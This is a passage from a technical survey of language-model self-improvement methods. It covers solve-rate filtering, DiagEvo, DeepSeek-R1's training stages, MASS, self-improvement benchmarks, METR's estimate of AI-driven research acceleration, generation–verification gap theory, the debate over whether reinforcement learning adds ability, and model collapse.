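| Extra attempts that continue part of a correct solution | 42.3 | 43.9 | 50.8 | 50.0 |

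Repetition and partial solutions helped in all four settings. The cap and the extra attempts each made one model slightly worse in one setting. With 16 samples, repetition cut the share of the easiest problems in Qwen2-VL's data from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the share of the hardest from 1.5% to 6.6%. Partial solutions rebalanced the data somewhat less but gave a better score, so the new solutions seem to have mattered as well as the balance of easy and hard problems.

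The three-group example suggests why extra attempts did little. Guo and colleagues gave each problem one more attempt for every failure. In the example, this rule adds 14,320 attempts, which would produce about 1,680 more right answers to medium problems, 720 to easy ones and only 79 to hard ones. Starting from part of a correct solution is more efficient, but it requires already having a correct solution. Of the four methods, only extra attempts can help with a problem that the model has never solved, but they rarely succeed at a solve rate of 1%.

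### Scores that go out of date

Optimisation changes the model, so the measurements used for selection can become outdated. Suppose the model solved a problem 30% of the time when the problem was scored. At that rate, a group of eight answers has a 94% chance of containing both right and wrong ones, which GRPO needs to learn from the reward. If training has since raised the solve rate to 99%, the chance is under 8%, but a filter using the old score would still select the problem. In the experiments by Bae and colleagues described earlier, difficulty filters worked better with current solve rates than with rates measured before training.

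Staleness affects the answers as well as the scores. Guo and colleagues trained InternVL2.5-4B on 40 samples per problem. When all 40 came from the original model, the average score was 48.1. When eight came from each of five rounds, with the model updated between rounds, it was 49.7, probably because the updated models found solutions that the original rarely produced. Collecting the data in stages also required training several intermediate models.

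### What refinement does for the training data

Inference refinement can supply the correct answers that the hard group lacks. If revision or search raised the success rate on hard problems from 1% to 5% per attempt, eight attempts per problem would yield 400 correct answers instead of 80 and solve about 337 problems at least once instead of 77. Plain sampling would need about 40 attempts per problem to solve as many. Refinement is therefore worth using here if a refined attempt uses less compute than about five ordinary ones.

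Refinement also increases the share of accepted answers that are right, even if the verifier doesn't change. At a 1% success rate, only 8% of the answers the imperfect verifier accepts are right. At a 5% success rate, the share rises to 32%, which is still poor data.

Guo and colleagues tested a version of this by having the model correct its wrong answers and adding the successful corrections to the training set. Qwen2-VL-7B then averaged 42.9, compared with about 41 for the plain loop. The average rose to 44.2 when the researchers also removed answers without written reasoning, which directly addressed the shrinking answers. This further gain shows that better selection still helps when the search is more successful.

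### Letting failures decide what to practise next

A model's mistakes in evaluation can inform the choice of its next training problems. *Learning What to Practice* (Wei, Ding and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiagEvo, which does this by adding a record of the model's weaknesses to the kind of proposer–solver training used in R-Zero. Difficulty alone is a crude guide to which problems to choose, because a model may fail many different problems for the same reason.

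Each round works as follows:

1. The proposer writes problems. Some are unrestricted, and others target a recorded weakness.
2. The solver answers each problem 12 times, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label. A filter keeps problems of intermediate difficulty if the top answer has at least 1.6 times as many votes as the runner-up.
3. The solver trains on the remaining problems with GRPO.
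4. A separate language model, the diagnostician, compares failed answers with answers that match the pseudo-label. It describes the earliest difference in reasoning in general terms and adds it to the record.
5. Software marks a weakness as mastered once the solver's answers to problems targeting it agree at least 70% of the time on average. New failures make it active again.

In one case, the solver was given the equation log₂(x − 1) + log₂(x − 5) = 3. The algebra gives x = 3 ± 2√3, but the second logarithm requires x to be above 5, so only the larger value is valid. One answer included this check and another did not, so the diagnostician recorded a failure to check which solutions are allowed. Later problems tested the same skill with square roots and inequalities. Agreement on such problems rose from 48% to 66% and then 75%, and the weakness was marked as mastered.

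The record also determines how much freedom the proposer has. If F_t is the number of failures recorded under active weaknesses after round t, the share of unrestricted problems in the next round is

1 / (1 + F_t/(kF₁)),

where k is a constant. With k = 1, for instance, half of the problems would be unrestricted when F_t equals the first round's count, and a third when it is twice as high. As the solver masters its known weaknesses, the proposer spends more time looking for unknown ones.

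DiagEvo averaged 72.3% on five maths tests with Qwen3-8B, compared with 67.8% for R-Zero. Wei and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time.

| Version | Maths average |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.3% |
| Only problems that target weaknesses | 70.1% |
| Only unrestricted problems | 69.5% |
| Weaknesses never marked as mastered | 70.1% |
| Untrained proposer | 68.5% |

The fourth row is partly a test of stale evaluation. When weaknesses are never marked as mastered, the proposer keeps returning to skills the solver already has. This version also lacks the feature that combines an active weakness with a mastered one in a single problem. Updating the record without that feature recovered 0.7 points, and adding the feature recovered the remaining 1.5.

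The majority-vote labels also became more accurate. On a shared set of problems from the fifth round, they were right 65% of the time after training with only unrestricted problems and a simple difficulty filter. Adding the record of weaknesses raised this to 72%, and requiring a clear lead in the vote raised it to 75%.

Like R-Zero, DiagEvo measures agreement rather than correctness, so a solver that makes the same mistake every time could appear to master a skill it lacks. The maths average rose for five rounds and then fell to 71.4% by the seventh. Wei and colleagues avoided most of that decline by choosing the checkpoint that scored best on 600 questions with known answers, so outside labels influenced when to stop, although they were not in the training data. The diagnostician was also an outside model, though a small model worked nearly as well as one with 235 billion parameters.

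### DeepSeek-R1, with a repair at every stage

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used a longer chain of stages to train its reasoning model R1. Its January 2025 report begins with an experiment, R1-Zero, in which GRPO trained the pretrained model DeepSeek-V3-Base directly, with rewards for correct answers and for the required format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 maths competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. However, R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages, so the company built a second pipeline:

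1. Fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base on thousands of long, readable reasoning examples. Some came from R1-Zero, with human annotators improving the results.
2. Apply reinforcement learning to maths, code, science and logic, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. Sample many answers from the resulting model and keep correct, readable ones, giving about 600,000 reasoning examples. Add about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and factual questions.
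4. Fine-tune DeepSeek-V3-Base again, from its original weights, on all 800,000 examples.
5. Apply reinforcement learning once more, using answer checks for reasoning and reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The finished model scored 79.8% on AIME 2024 and 97.3% on MATH-500. Those scores are now old, but the order of the stages is still instructive. Reinforcement learning produced solutions that the pretrained model rarely generated, and rejection sampling filtered them into a dataset. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the pretrained model on that dataset gave it the same ability with fewer flaws, so the last stage started from a better model than R1-Zero did.

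The dataset also improved models other than R1. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on the 800,000 examples raised its AIME 2024 score to 72.6%, while applying large-scale reinforcement learning directly to the same model gave only 47.0%. This smaller model gained more from a larger model's data than from reinforcement learning on its own attempts.

R1 is a better model than the one that started the process, but its pipeline provides no evidence that R1 is better at improving models. People saw the faults in R1-Zero, chose how to fix them and set the order of the stages. R1 did not run a later version of the pipeline.

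### One model in every role

In *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision*, Lee, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave more of these jobs to the model. Their method, MASS, uses one model to do research tasks, judge the results and redesign how it works. The model organises copies of itself using a workflow, a written plan that gives each copy a role, instructions, a place in the order and a description of what to return.

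For each task, one cycle has five steps:

1. The model carries out the task under the current workflow.
2. It compares the result with the best so far and explains its verdict.
3. It uses these comparisons to write a new workflow, and the search repeats.
4. It runs the best workflow 18 times, compares the results in pairs and ranks them. The top 15 records of the work become training data.
5. Software removes the workflow from the main prompt, and the model trains on the records, so that it learns to organise the work without being told how.

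The updated model then takes over all three roles. The first three steps are inference refinement, the fourth is selection and the fifth is optimisation. Lee and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B and 12 programming tasks in finance, robotics and pharmacy, which GPT-5.5 had written. They set aside three tasks for testing. The search found no successful workflow for one of the other nine, so that task supplied no data, as with the unsolved problems in the three-group example. The first cycle trained on only 119 records, but they contained 17.2 million tokens for the model to learn.

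GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which had no part in training, judged the results. On the three test tasks, they preferred the first updated model to the original in 53.9% of decided comparisons, and the second in 69.9%. Results on public benchmarks were mixed. The score on MLR-Bench, a test of machine learning research, rose from 1.58 to 2.40, and accuracy on ScienceAgentBench rose from about 29% to 32%. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, fell from 37.3 to 35.2, roughly within the variation between runs.

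These scores show that the model is better, but a stronger model might do well even with a poor plan. To show that it is also a better improver, an experiment has to compare two improvers with the same executor. Lee and colleagues did this by giving the original model workflows written by its successor.

| Who carries out the task, and who wrote the workflow | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
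| New model, new workflow | Old model, old workflow | 80% |
| Old model, new workflow | Old model, old workflow | 64% |
| Old model, new workflow | New model, new workflow | 29% |

The second row isolates the workflows, and the new ones were better. The third isolates the ability to carry them out, which had also improved. The model also became a better judge, although its training records contained only task-solving. Its agreement with the outside judges rose from 73% to 91% after one cycle and 93% after two.

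This is direct evidence of a better improver, but only for one part of the loop, because the researchers still chose the tasks, the search procedure and the training recipe. The transfer test covered one cycle of training and 12 tasks, most of which had also supplied training data. Agreement with two language models may also partly reflect those models' biases.

In one experiment, replacing only the judge with GPT-5.5 helped less than replacing both the judge and the planner, the model that wrote the workflows. This suggests that the loop was slowest at using the judge's feedback, so a loop with a fairly good evaluator can still progress slowly.

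The structure of the work also affected how well the model learned from it. In a separate test, a model trained on records of coordinated copies beat the original 68.3% of the time. A model trained on records of a single copy beat it 64.0% of the time, although it processed about 1.4 times as many tokens. This may be partly because the coordinated copies did better work in the first place. Lee and colleagues also used the outside judges to choose checkpoints in this test, so the result is weaker evidence about a loop that has to supervise itself.

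### Agents that redesign the recipe

While MASS searches for better ways to do a task, other systems search for better ways to train a model. *Autodata* (2026), from Meta's FAIR laboratory, has an agent act as a data scientist. The agent generates training examples, inspects them, measures how well they work and revises how it generates them. This method gave better results on computer science research, legal reasoning and problems about mathematical objects than older ways of making synthetic data.

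Training the agent to be a better data scientist, using the same measures of success, produced an even larger gain. The first result shows that an agent can improve a model's data, and the second shows that training the agent makes the data it produces more useful. This agent was trained to make data, whereas the model in MASS was trained only to do the tasks and became better at planning as a side effect.

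Two benchmarks test how well agents design training methods more generally. In AI4AI-Bench, agents design training algorithms. In *RSI-Exam*, they revise a method or the software around a model, and their revisions must run as working code. *RecurSciBench* (2026) groups the two as tests of repeated research and algorithm optimisation, and contrasts them with RSIBench-Data, where agents produce data to improve a target model. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) lists RSI-Exam among tests of digital rather than physical self-improvement.

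A high score on either benchmark shows that an agent is good at making improvements at the time of the test, but not that it became good through self-improvement. Showing that would require giving the agent the same test, with the same budget, before and after a round of its own loop.

Scores can also hide differences in how hard a gain was to achieve. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which agents train models and modify their software, uses an index that averages

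(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

over five benchmarks, where s₀ is the initial score and s the final one. A rise from 60% to 80% counts the same as one from 90% to 95%, since each closes half of the remaining gap. The index is negative if the system gets worse. It measures the improved system, so comparing improvers still requires giving them the same starting system.

*RSI-Env* (2026) points out that in RSIGym's experiments, the updated systems did not take over later rounds of research. In *RSI-Env*'s own environment they do, in some settings without any benchmark feedback. This comes closer to testing whether improvement compounds, with a better improver producing an even better one.

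Gains may also fail to carry over to new tasks. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested existing methods at five levels of distance from the conditions in which the systems had improved, and found inconsistent gains across the levels. A plausible reason is that the systems had fitted to the available checks. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% relied on targets that a machine could check, such as test suites and answer keys. A system that does well on such targets may be less useful for tasks that lack them.

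### AI's effect on research at Anthropic

Benchmarks of single agents leave out the people, computers and organisation that produce a leading model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied the whole process at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks working with internal data on models, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

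Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

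The faster pace alone does not show that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that growth in computing power was not the explanation. METR tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other factors were probably more important in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help.

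The doubling measures better models arriving sooner. The 80% estimate concerns the improver, here Anthropic's researchers and the AI they use. If the estimate is right, together they have become considerably more productive, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But it is little evidence of what the models could do without the researchers, and it is the least certain number in the assessment. Outsiders can also do little to check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

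## Where the gains come from and where they stop

A model that learns only from its own judgements gains no new information, but it can still improve, as PaLM did when it was trained on its own majority-vote answers. The usual explanation is that judging an answer can be easier than producing one. For example, checking a completed Sudoku grid takes one pass over the rows, columns and boxes, while completing it may take a long search.

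### The generation–verification gap

Song and colleagues turned this explanation into something measurable. Let f be the model that writes answers, g the model that judges them, and J(f) the average quality of f's answers, which on a maths test is its accuracy. The judge gives each answer y to a question x a weight w(x, y), such as 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Reweighting the answers gives a new distribution,

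f_w(y | x) ∝ f(y | x) · w(x, y),

and the generation–verification gap is the improvement that comes from judging alone:

gap(f, g) = J(f_w) − J(f).

In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. Take one problem with solve rate p, and suppose that the model accepts a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones. The earlier formula for filtered answers then gives

gap = p(1 − p)(a − b) / (pa + (1 − p)b).

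The gap is zero if the model accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative if it accepts wrong ones more often. The next table assumes a mediocre judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The relative gap is the gap divided by the room left for improvement, 1 − p.

| Solve rate | Right answers among those accepted | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 points | 9% |
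| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points | 33% |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points | 47% |

The judge is equally good in every row, but the gap is smallest for the problem the model solves most often. A small gap can therefore mean either a poor judge or a model with little left to gain, and the relative gap helps distinguish the two.

Turning a gap into a better model also requires the model's answers to vary, because a judge cannot choose among identical answers. Training must then reproduce the filtered distribution. If it loses at most ε in quality, the new model improves by at least gap − ε. The improvement can also exceed the gap for unrelated reasons. In Song and colleagues' experiments, this happened with two models after one round because fine-tuning had taught them the required answer format.

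### Where the gap grows and where it vanishes

Song and colleagues measured the gap in pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once. When the models reasoned before giving a score, the relative gap on maths rose roughly with the logarithm of the computation used in pretraining. Some of the weakest models, including Llama 2 7B, lacked a positive gap under nearly every method of judging, even though they could solve some of the problems. When one model judged another, the gap grew with the size of the judge and shrank with the size of the model that wrote the answers, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot.

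The gap also depends on the task. The next table shows results for three Qwen2 models on trivia questions and 4×4 Sudoku puzzles.

| | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, accuracy | 13.9% | 29.1% | 41.5% |
| Trivia, gap | 0.0 points | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| Sudoku, accuracy | 0.6% | 2.1% | 8.8% |
| Sudoku, gap | 0.0 points | −0.1 points | 17.0 points |

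On trivia, models of every size gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. A model that has not learned a fact has little to check an answer against. On Sudoku, where checking a grid is much easier than solving it, filtering roughly tripled the largest model's accuracy but did nothing for the smaller ones. Filtering helps only if the model can carry out the check, and Song and colleagues suggest that most models' pretraining data included examples of maths being marked but few of Sudokus being checked.

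The gap shrinks quickly when the process is repeated. In Qwen1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. If a judge made new, independent mistakes in every round, the gains would last longer. According to the formula, a judge that accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones would then double the odds of a right answer each time, raising accuracy from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89%. But a judge that wrongly accepts a particular answer will probably accept it again, and these are the wrong answers that remain after filtering. The acceptance rate for wrong answers therefore approaches the rate for right ones, and the gap closes.

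This may be why the gap closed after one round when the 7-billion-parameter model judged answers without reasoning first. Different ways of judging led to different mistakes, so combining them helped. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, no single method gave a gap above 2.5 points, but keeping only answers that passed all three methods gave a gap of 3.7 points.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

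Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, examined how the gap for factual knowledge develops during training. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures the disease Blue Striped Axzazari, so that no model could have seen them before. They trained eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on ten paraphrases of each fact. They then tested whether a model could name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

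All the models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them, and further training closed this gap for most models. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. After training on changed answers for some of the facts, the models gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed both the old answer and the new one.

Davidson and colleagues found similar stages when they tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither recall nor recognise the least-covered facts. They could recognise but not recall facts with somewhat more coverage, and could do both for the best-covered ones.

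These results are compatible with the near-zero gap on trivia because the models in the two studies judged different answers. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer in half of their recognition tests, whereas a model in a self-improvement loop has to produce it. Suppose a model accepts 80% of right answers and rejects 80% of wrong ones, but recalls a fact in 1% of its attempts. Filtering its answers raises the share that are right from 1% to only 3.9%. A model is also likely to find its own mistakes more plausible than wrong answers from elsewhere, so it may reject fewer of them. Recognition is therefore of little use in a loop unless another source, such as a search engine, supplies candidate answers.

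### Sharpening

Huang and colleagues offer a theory of how a model can improve without new information. They define a self-reward as any score that comes from the model alone, and sharpening as training that moves probability towards answers with a high self-reward. Majority voting fits this definition, with the self-reward of an answer being the total probability of all responses that reach the same conclusion. Their theorems use a simpler self-reward, the log-probability that the original model gives to the whole answer:

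r(y | x) = log π_base(y | x).

A model can need training to give the answer to which it already assigns the highest probability, because it writes one token at a time and the most likely first token may not begin the most likely answer. Suppose an answer starts with A 60% of the time, followed by one of ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. It starts with B the other 40% of the time, and one continuation follows B 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 36%. Always choosing the most likely token leads to A and misses the most likely answer. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the most likely one can require an impractically large search.

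Huang and colleagues' basic method samples N answers to each question, keeps the one with the highest probability and fine-tunes the model on it. This works only if the best answer y* turns up among the samples. They measure how hard that is with a coverage coefficient,

C = E[1 / π_base(y* | x)],

which is the average number of samples needed to draw the best answer once. If its probability is 1% on every question, C is 100. If it is 50% on half of the questions and 0.1% on the other half, C is 501, so the average depends mainly on the hardest questions.

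Their lower bound shows that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to C. Fine-tuning on the best of N answers roughly matches this bound if the model is flexible enough to represent the result. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely answers can avoid the dependence on C, but the proof requires further assumptions about the model's structure.

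The theorems show when training can make a model reliably give the answer that was most likely before training. Whether that answer is correct is a separate, empirical question. The theorems also imply that once the model nearly always gives that answer, this self-reward can't improve it further, and its accuracy is about the share of questions on which that answer is correct.

In the experiments, correct answers did tend to have higher probabilities. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, on the most likely of 50 answers to each question. Its accuracy was 19% higher on MATH and 12% higher on a logic test, but less than 2% higher on GSM8K, than when the original model took its most likely token at each step (all relative increases, at the best checkpoint). In a separate test that selected answers without any training, most of the benefit came from the first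 10 or 20 samples. Sometimes more samples made the results worse, either because the model was too weak for its probabilities to be informative or because short answers with little reasoning had the highest probabilities.

### A model of how improvement slows

*Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (Sun, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives equations for the whole course of training. It measures ability by uncertainty, the average negative log-probability that the model gives to its answers, so lower is better. U_s is the uncertainty of an ordinary answer, and U_v is the uncertainty of an answer that the model selects from 16 candidates. To select an answer, the model discards the candidates it scores badly, then chooses the remaining one with the lowest uncertainty per token. The model trains on the selected answers.

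If G = U_s − U_v is the gap between the two, the equations can be written as

dU_s/dt = −αk(G − G_∞),  dU_v/dt = −βk(G − G_∞),

where α is larger than β, so the solver improves faster than the verifier, and G_∞ is the gap at which progress stops. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

dG/dt = −k(α − β)(G − G_∞),

so the gap shrinks exponentially towards G_∞. Over any period, U_s falls by α/(α − β) times as much as the gap does. The solver therefore ends at

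U_s(∞) = U_s(0) − α/(α − β) × (G(0) − G_∞).

For example, with α = 2 and β = 1, the solver's uncertainty falls by 16 and the verifier's by 8 as the gap closes from 10 to 2.

These curves account for over 90% of the variation in uncertainty across ten passes of training on Phi-4-mini. This is weaker support than it sounds, because many curves that fall and then level off would fit ten passes well, and Sun and colleagues fitted all ten rather than forecasting the later ones from the earlier ones. Training also directly lowers the uncertainty of the selected answers, so some decline is expected in any case.

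Uncertainty can also be a poor guide to accuracy. Two Phi models eventually became less accurate on MATH even as their uncertainty kept falling, probably because they were training on confident mistakes. A third, Phi-4-mini, improved from 30.3% to 45.1% on the MATH questions it trained on.

The formula also implies, oddly, that a solver that starts out worse can end up better. If α is 2, β is 1, G_∞ is zero and the verifier starts at 10, a solver that starts at 14 ends at 6, while a worse one that starts at 20 ends at 0. The coefficients must therefore differ from model to model, so the equations are more useful for describing a run than for predicting the limit of a new one.

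### When disagreement between models helps

A second model can help overcome these limits without an answer key by supplying information that the first one lacks. How much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 60% of questions, their errors are independent, and each wrong answer is one of ten equally likely ones. When the models agree, they are right 96% of the time. When they disagree, each is right only 38% of the time, so disagreement is a useful warning. If the models always make the same mistakes, they always agree, so their agreement gives no information about which answers are right.

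Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, used this idea to train three small models from different families together. The models answer a question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer, y_N, serves as the group's conclusion. Every other answer y_i then gets the score

r_i = log p_i(y_N | x, y_i) − log p_i(y_N | x),

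where p_i is the probability given by the model that wrote y_i. The score measures how much a model's own answer helps it predict the conclusion. The last model trains on y_N with full weight. Each of the others trains on its own answer with weight σ(−r_i/3), which is 0.27 for a score of 3, 0.5 for a score of 0 and 0.73 for a score of −3.

Feng and colleagues describe the larger updates as corrections, but each model trains on its own answer, so the formula seems to reinforce an answer more strongly when it is less consistent with the conclusion. Any movement towards the group may come from the last position, which the models take in random order, and from having seen the earlier answers.

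Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three maths tests. The best judge of a model's answers was usually one of the other models, which supports the case for mixing model families. After training, the total gap between the models' answers and those their best judges would select was 26% to 40% smaller. Less varied answers could explain part of that fall, because they leave a judge less to choose from. The models also trained on the test questions, though without the answers, so the gains may be smaller on new questions.

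### The remaining gap to true labels

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, tested how close a model given only questions can get to one trained with correct labels. Most of their experiments used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver must work out who does which. Every puzzle has one solution, and adding people makes it harder.

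In the basic method, the model writes eight answers to each puzzle and judges each one 16 times. An answer counts as right or wrong only if a large enough share of the verdicts agree (60% by default). The model then trains with DPO on pairs of answers, one judged right and one judged wrong. In a variant, the model first criticises and revises its answers. The table gives results for Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model. The model trained on puzzles with two or three people, and the versions marked "easy to hard" then trained for a round on puzzles with four or five.

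| Training | All puzzles | Puzzles with 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 10.3% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Own verdicts with revision, one round | 42.2% | 17.1% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| Own verdicts, easy to hard | 44.8% | 20.6% |
| True labels, one round | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| True labels, easy to hard | 53.3% | 28.2% |

The first round of self-training added 9.7 points, the second 2.6 and the third 0.8. Qi and colleagues report a remaining gap of 8 to 13 points between self-training and training on true labels, but they compare every method with two rounds of true labels. When the number of rounds is equal, the gap is 5.9 points after one round and 8.5 after two.

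A poor judge explains part of this. On a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the untrained model accepted 26 of the right ones and 21 of the wrong ones, so it could barely tell them apart. After one round of training, it accepted 31 of the right ones and 9 of the wrong ones. The second round still brought a much smaller gain than the first, so a judge that fails to improve cannot be the only reason progress slows.

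When true labels are scarce, they may help most on the harder problems. In the Knights and Knaves experiment, using the model's own verdicts on the easy puzzles and then true labels on the harder ones gave 53.3%, the same as using true labels throughout. The reverse order gave at most 48.0%. Sun and colleagues found that the timing of outside data made little difference, but they added answers from a stronger model to a fixed set of questions. In the puzzle experiment, the later labels also covered harder puzzles, so difficulty may matter more than timing.

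The gap between self-training and training on true labels varied widely between models. Gemma 3 12B reached 52.8% with revision and 53.6% with one round of training on true labels. Qwen2.5-7B reached 19.4% on its own verdicts and 30.6% with true labels. Self-training on a broader set of reasoning problems helped less, raising Gemma 3 4B's score on MATH500 from 75.8% to 77.4%.

Three rounds of self-training also raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on Knights and Knaves by 13 points, but barely changed the share of puzzles it could solve within 32 attempts (pass@32), which went from 78.0% to 78.8%. We would expect this pattern from sharpening.

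### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Reinforcement learning with an answer key brings in outside information, so the limit on self-training does not apply to it. Researchers still disagree about whether it teaches models to solve new problems or mainly makes them more likely to give solutions they could already produce.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) questions whether reinforcement learning teaches models new ways of reasoning. Trained models did better than their base models (the versions before reinforcement learning) with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. The base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and the range of problems the trained models could solve often narrowed as training went on. Six popular algorithms gave similar results.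 Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

A model can lead at one value of k and trail at another. Suppose a test has two problems.

| | Solve rate, problem A | Solve rate, problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0.1% | 45% | 61% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model solves more problems if a checker can pick out a correct answer from 256 attempts. With that many attempts, though, lucky guesses can inflate both models' scores on problems with short numerical answers.

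On the other side, Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a model for much longer with ProRL (2025) and reported that it solved problems the base model had never solved. A longer run gives rare solutions time to become common, because rewarding an answer makes it more likely to appear in later batches. The latest paper in the dispute, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), argues that training on a planned sequence of problems can also take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

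The order of training problems could matter because easier problems can give a model practice at steps it rarely gets right, which it can then combine to solve harder problems. Suppose a hard problem requires two independent steps, and the base model gets each right 1% of the time. It solves the whole problem on average once in 10,000 attempts, so it has only a 2.5% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If practice on easier problems raises its success rate on each step to 50%, it solves the hard problem 25% of the time.

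The choice of task also affects the result. Gemma 3 4B solved 93.8% of MATH500 within 32 attempts before any training, so that test leaves little room for training to add newly solved problems. Problems that the base model almost always fails leave more room, but whether a problem counts as "never solved" depends on the number of attempts. If a model fails a problem 256 times in a row, its true solve rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at the 95% confidence limit.

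The two sides therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Short runs on familiar tasks seem mostly to make the model more likely to produce solutions it can already find, while longer or better-ordered training may teach it solutions that the base model would almost never produce. A fair test would give the base model and the trained model the same large number of attempts at problems whose answers are hard to guess, and repeat the comparison as training continues.

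## Collapse, false rewards and inherited errors

A model may stop improving once it has nothing more to learn from the loop, but some loops make it worse. The model's output can lose variety, the reward can stop tracking what it was meant to measure, and the training data can carry unwanted behaviour from one model to the next. External checks on the answers prevent only some of these problems.

### How variety disappears

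*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when each generation of models trains on the previous generation's output. In "early model collapse", the models lose rare events, the tails of the distribution. In "late model collapse", their output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance.

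The simplest example needs no language model. A Gaussian, or bell curve, has only a mean and a variance. Draw n samples from one, fit a new Gaussian to them, draw n samples from that, and repeat. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, give the exact rule for the variance:

σ²_{k+1} = σ²_k × χ²_{n−1} / (n − 1),

where χ²_{n−1} is a random quantity that averages n − 1. Averaged over many runs, the variance therefore never changes, yet in practically every run it eventually shrinks to zero. Both can be true because the changes multiply. If each round is equally likely to raise the variance by half or cut it by half, the average stays the same, but one rise and one cut leave only 1.5 × 0.5 = 75% of the original. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up while the rest shrink.

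With n samples per round, the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/(n − 1) per round on average, so a typical run has about e^(−k/(n−1)) of its original variance after k rounds. For n = 100, this gives the following values.

| Rounds | Typical variance | Typical standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 500 | 0.006 | 0.08 |

Using 10,000 samples per round would slow the process about a hundredfold. But once the variance reaches zero, all the samples are identical and nothing in the process can restore variety. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) warns that averaged error can miss this kind of collapse, as the constant average variance does here.

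Rare words disappear in a similar way, and much sooner than common ones. If each round redraws a corpus using the current word frequencies, a word that appears once in the original has about a 16% chance of surviving ten rounds, and a word that appears ten times has about an 82% chance, according to Suresh and colleagues' formula.

Real loops rarely sample faithfully from the model, because low temperatures and filters favour typical output. If each round's samples have 90% of the variance of the model that produced them, ten rounds leave 35% of the original variance, no matter how many samples there are. *ForTIFAI* (2025) reports rapid collapse in a simulation with biased sampling and 10,000 samples per round, and proposes a training loss that gives more weight to tokens the model predicts with low confidence.

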